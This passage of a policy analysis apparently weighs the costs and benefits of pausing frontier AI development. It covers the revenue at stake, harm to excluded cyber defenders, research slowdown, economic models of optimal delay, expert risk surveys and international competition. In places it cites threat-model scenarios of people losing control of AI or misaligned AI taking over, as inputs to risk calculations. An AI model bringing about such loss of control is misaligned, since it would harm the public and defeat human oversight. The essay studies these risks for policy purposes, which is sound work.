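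The new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They also describe a proposal from a group of business leaders to authorize the government to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models. Some members of Congress want to go further, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, who is quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* calling for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but they will still need the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that ideas ranging from mandatory kill switches to a ban on superintelligence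 have support in both parties, but that the scope and timing of any law are uncertain.

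## What pausing costs and who pays

Laws that bind every developer would stop a pause from favouring rivals, but someone would still bear the cost. Who bears it depends on whether the gate delays a release, restricts access, stops internal use or stops training. The table roughly estimates the cost of two weeks of each, and each estimate depends heavily on the assumption beside it.

| Action, for two weeks | Who bears most of the cost | Rough size | Assumption |
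|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a release | The developer, and people waiting for the new model | At most $2.7 billion of revenue in those weeks | The developer loses every sale |
| Restrict access | Excluded customers, including some who defend networks | $190 million for each 1 percent of cybercrime losses the model would prevent | Cybercrime costs $500 billion a year |
| Stop internal use | The developer's researchers, including those working on safety | About three days of research | The model makes research 25 percent faster |
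| Stop training | The developer, and later its customers | Up to $1.4 billion of rent on one set of contracts | Every rented chip sits idle |

### What the developer loses

Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. That is about $2.7 billion every two weeks, which is the most revenue OpenAI could lose during a two-week pause. The actual loss would probably be much smaller, because delaying a new model leaves the existing ones on sale.

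Losses could continue after the release if customers had moved to a rival. Anthropic's 2026 prospectus for its planned stock market listing gives some idea of how much a late model matters. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of the company's revenue in the latest quarter, and that no leading company has stayed ahead for long. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi's commentary on the prospectus, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45 percent in three months, after growth of 145 percent the quarter before. Zvi links the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals'.

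If Anthropic's whole growth path had run two weeks late, at 45 percent growth a quarter, its revenue would have been about 5.5 percent lower at any moment, or $0.9 billion lower over the third quarter. If it kept growing at that rate and never made up the two weeks, its total lost revenue would exceed two weeks' full revenue within three quarters. This estimate could be too high because it attributes all the growth to new models, or too low because it leaves out customers who switch permanently.

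Lost revenue also reduces profit almost one for one in the short term. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that Anthropic's income depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed.

A training pause could waste some of that infrastructure. Anthropic expects to owe about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026 under its agreements with SpaceXAI alone, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Two weeks of that is $1.4 billion, but Anthropic would waste all of it only if the chips sat idle. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes the prospectus's description of the company's computing power as "a single, fungible pool" and notes that demand has historically exceeded supply. Chips freed from training could therefore serve customers,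 and a short pause might even raise revenue. The prospectus also warns that some rented equipment may not suit the company's needs if they change, so Anthropic may not be able to switch all of it to serving customers.

### What everyone else loses

Most customers lose little when a release is late, because they still have the previous model. People excluded by restricted access lose more, because a model that can find flaws in software is as useful to those who repair them as to attackers. If wide access would let defenders prevent 1 percent of the $500 billion a year that Anterola and colleagues take as the cost of cybercrime, two weeks without the model would lose about $190 million. Across the plausible range for cybercrime losses, that figure would be between about $40 million and $380 million. Vetted access recovers part of this, mainly for large firms with security departments, while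 small hospitals and volunteers who maintain free software may wait longer. Restricting access also keeps the model from attackers, so it could still be a net benefit.

When a developer stops internal use of a model, it mostly loses research time. If the model makes researchers 25 percent faster, in two weeks without it they lose 2.8 days of work at the pace they keep with the model. Outsiders don't know the real speed-up. Safety researchers lose the same tool, which could slow the repairs needed to end the pause.

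Pausing could do the most harm to people whom AI might otherwise have saved. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, or 2.4 million in two weeks. A pause would lead to that many deaths only if it delayed an AI that could prevent all of them by two full weeks. Delaying a better coding assistant by two weeks would have nothing like that effect, but halting frontier research for several years might have some of it.

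### Economic models of delay

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that is either beneficial or harmful, but nobody knows which. People can find out by using more of it or by waiting. In the model, the company is more willing to take risks than society is, because it doesn't bear all the harm or because it captures a large share of the gains. It may also know more than the regulator. Nobody can scale the technology back once it has grown.

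The argument for delay is much stronger when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because it can't withdraw them later. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a model is harmful, a month of its use is worth $1 billion if it isn't, and waiting a month would reveal whether it is. If a harmful model did $5 billion of damage before its developer withdrew it, immediate release would be worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 5, or $0.7 billion on average. If nobody could withdraw the model and it did $100 billion of damage, immediate release would be worth −$4.05 billion on average, so waiting would be better.

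Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may expand in each period that the regulator revises as evidence arrives, gives the best worst-case result. When there is a finite number of possible levels, it is also the only rule with that result that the regulator would still have reason to follow at every later stage, so the regulator has less reason to break its promises. A tiered gate is a coarse version of this limit, since each tier permits a different amount of use. The proof doesn't determine how long a pause should last, and it assumes a single company and a regulator that can fully enforce the cap.

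*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) finds that gradual adoption is best when society can learn about the risks over time. If the harm is large and grows with the technology's productivity, society should adopt the technology more slowly when progress is faster. The paper also finds that one rule for every sector generally isn't enough, which supports restricting a model's dangerous uses first.

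In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce AI risk, or roughly $300 billion for the United States, is justified even if future generations are given no weight.

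The optimal amount to spend on reducing AI risk depends on how much of the risk the spending removes. Klement's summary in *preventing the terminator scenario* gives an optimum of 5.9 percent of GDP if the spending removes only a fifth of the risk, and 29.5 percent if people also value the lives of their children and grandchildren. A pause counts as such spending only if someone uses the time to reduce the risk.

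Jones's earlier work, from 2024, weighs growth against extinction. A planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. According to Bostrom, the result is very sensitive to how quickly extra income loses its value. A one-off gamble shows why. Suppose a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, and higher income adds g to wellbeing in the same units. The gamble is worthwhile if the risk of extinction is below

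g / (6 + g)

If every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, becoming ten times richer justifies a risk of up to 28 percent, and becoming a hundred times richer justifies up to 43 percent. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, the limits are 13 and 14 percent, and even greater wealth barely raises them. People who agree on every fact about AI could still disagree about a pause because they value wealth differently.

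Other assumptions can push the answer either way. In Jones's model, much higher risks are tolerable if AI extends lives, because people then gain years of life as well as money. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extends the model to allow for pausing deployment to work on safety and for growth without AI. Allowing for growth without AI weakens the case for accepting high risks.

Bostrom's own model shows how much life extension matters. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence cured ageing. Launching it at once raises average life expectancy if

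(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

where p is the chance that it kills everyone. The condition holds for any p below 97 percent. If the gain were only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. A longer average life doesn't make a 97 percent risk acceptable, since almost every launch would kill everyone and the average would come from the few that succeeded. The model also counts only people who are alive now.

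Even so, Bostrom's analysis often favours waiting. If people have 40 years left to live on average, about 2.5 percent of them die each year. Suppose the risk from launching starts at 20 percent and safety research cuts it by a fifth each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk by 4 percentage points, while ordinary deaths lower the average person's chance of benefiting by about 2 points. Waiting remains worthwhile for three years, until the risk has fallen to about 10 percent. If the risk starts at 5 percent, waiting isn't worthwhile. In many of Bostrom's cases, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which is roughly where a release gate would stop a model. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

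### Paying with time and computing power

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats the pause itself as something that can be dangerous, because the existing model stays in use. It follows a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance that people lose control of it. The value of pausing for one more month is

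v = mA − w

where m is the protection that a month of safety research adds, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the danger of running the current model for another month. At the start, v is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, and a year's pause reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. By month 16, the current model is so dangerous, and so little development remains, that pausing raises the risk.

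All of this depends on m, the productivity of safety research. If research achieves nothing, m is zero and every pause only adds danger. Nobody has measured m, so Gan chose the value that reproduces the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict regulation would cut the risk to 40 percent. The model therefore can't be used to confirm that judgement, only to work out what follows from it.

The model also shows that a small average loss over five years can mean a very large one for early customers. One policy keeps the monthly risk under a fixed ceiling and delays development by no more than a year. At the assumed research productivity, the version with the smallest loss takes away 4.1 percent of the value customers would get from five years of AI services, but about half the value of the first two years. It leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. If the regulator must allow for research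 that is only 69 percent as productive, customers lose 13 percent over five years under a stricter version and get nothing in the first two.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan asks whether extra safety research should take computing power from customers or from research on stronger models. The first option reduces service to customers now, and the second delays better models. In the baseline scenario, taking computing power from customers does less harm, but the reverse is true once research on stronger models uses more than about 64 percent of computing power. According to one developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers. Some of that may not be research on stronger models, but it suggests that developers could fund more safety work without taking much from customers.

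### What experts think the danger is

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 AI experts. They came from 37 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). The experts rated 24 kinds of risk, assuming current trends continued for five years. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their estimates after seeing the group's.

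They gave at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe for 18 of the 24. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports a one-in-five chance that AI gains dangerous weapons capabilities or causes mass harm that could kill millions.

These figures are hard to use for setting a gate. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in five years, the chance of at least one would be 85 percent. If they all came from the same few events, it could be close to 10 percent. The survey also counts very different outcomes as catastrophes, including more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, and intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. Valued at $10 million a life, a million deaths come to $10 trillion, 100 times the financial threshold.

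That difference can decide whether a strict gate is worth having. By the earlier break-even calculation, a worst-of rule that guards against a $100 billion disaster beats a two-of-five rule only if a false pause costs less than $1.6 billion. A two-week pause at OpenAI could cost up to $2.7 billion. For a disaster with a million deaths, the break-even limit rises to $156 billion.

AI experts have no track record of predicting unprecedented catastrophes, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to join a survey like MIT's. Other estimates differ widely. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites a forecasting group that gave a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. These estimates can't confirm or contradict the MIT survey because they cover different outcomes and periods.

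A regulator also needs to know how much a pause would change the risk. Abaluck makes this point about forecasts in general, but warns that the answer depends on the details of the intervention. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 that comes closer to estimating this by asking forecasters about harm under specific scenarios for AI progress. Comparing their answers across scenarios gives some idea of how much danger rapid progress adds.

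The MIT survey helps show who would be harmed by not pausing. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts considered AI users and other affected people the most vulnerable, and developers and governments the most responsible for reducing the danger. A developer pays for much of a pause directly but bears only part of the harm if it continues deployment, so it will tend to underestimate the value of pausing.

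Evidence of support for pausing is weaker. Semafor reports that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including senior executives, signed a petition for tools to "buy time to address emerging risks". A petition counts only supporters, so it can't show what share of employees or the public supports a pause. A useful public poll would specify what would stop, for how long and with what consequences, since people who favour caution in general might object to losing a tool they use every day.

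### Making pauses cheaper

A graded response is less disruptive than a full stop because it restricts only what is dangerous. With Astra, for example, most of the burden fell on security workers who had to wait for the advanced hacking functions. This advantage depends on safeguards that can separate dangerous uses from safe ones.

Preparing safeguards early can remove the need for a pause, as it did for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and takes 12 weeks to build, and each week of delay costs $100 million. Starting early is then worthwhile if the model has more than about a 4 percent chance of needing the safeguard. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports Anthropic's warning that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. A developer that expects this has even more reason to build safeguards before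 it knows which model will need them.

Short automatic reviews reduce the time lost to false alarms. Suppose every alarm causes a two-week pause. If a three-day review cleared 80 percent of acceptable systems and the rest stayed paused for the full two weeks, the average false pause would fall from 14 days to 5.2. But if the review wrongly cleared 10 percent of the dangerous systems that the gate had caught, the catch rate in the earlier example would drop from 96.9 to 87 percent.

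During a training pause, the developer also has to decide how to use the spare chips. In Gan's model, moving them to safety research makes that research 2.16 times as productive as usual, while giving all computing power to customers halves the research's output. Serving customers makes the pause cheaper for the developer, but the pause then produces less than a quarter as much safety research. A rule could require a minimum share for safety research and let the developer sell the rest.

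### The largest firms and the least careful ones

When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all backed a slowdown in September 2026, some people suspected their motives. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* asks whether the slowdown is "a Safety Pause or a Strategic Retreat" and points out that Anthropic and OpenAI are competing for market dominance ahead of their share listings. A pause could preserve the leaders' position, and the cost of the gate falls hardest on small companies. A $50 million safety review would cost 0.07 percent of annual revenue for a company earning $70 billion a year, but 10 percent for one earning $500 million.

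A company's ability to withstand a long pause depends on its income from outside AI as well as its size. Google and Meta have large other businesses to support them, while Anthropic gets nearly all its revenue from AI. A gate can spare small developers by applying only to models above a set level of capability, and a public body could pay for the tests. Both measures should depend on the model's capabilities rather than the developer's size, since a small company can build a dangerous model.

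The objection that a pause would send customers to less careful firms is harder to answer. According to Yeni Şafak, openly downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. If closed developers held back new releases for three months and open models kept improving at the same rate, customers would soon have a free alternative almost as good, from a developer that might have no gates at all. A pause that covers only the most careful companies should therefore be short, or it will move customers to products with fewer safeguards.

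When countries compete, the effect of a pause depends on the type of restriction as well as its length. *Agreements Have a Clock* simulates a leading country that slows down while a rival does not. A monthly cap on risk lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the chance that one happens somewhere. The cap delays the leader mostly near the end, when its models are most capable, which lets the rival catch up at a dangerous stage. Reserving fixed shares of computing power for customers and safety research spreads the delay over the whole period. A tiered gate acts more like the cap, because it does little until a model becomes dangerous. Starting some restrictions at lower levels would spread the delay more evenly, but companies would also face delays on models that turn out to be harmless.
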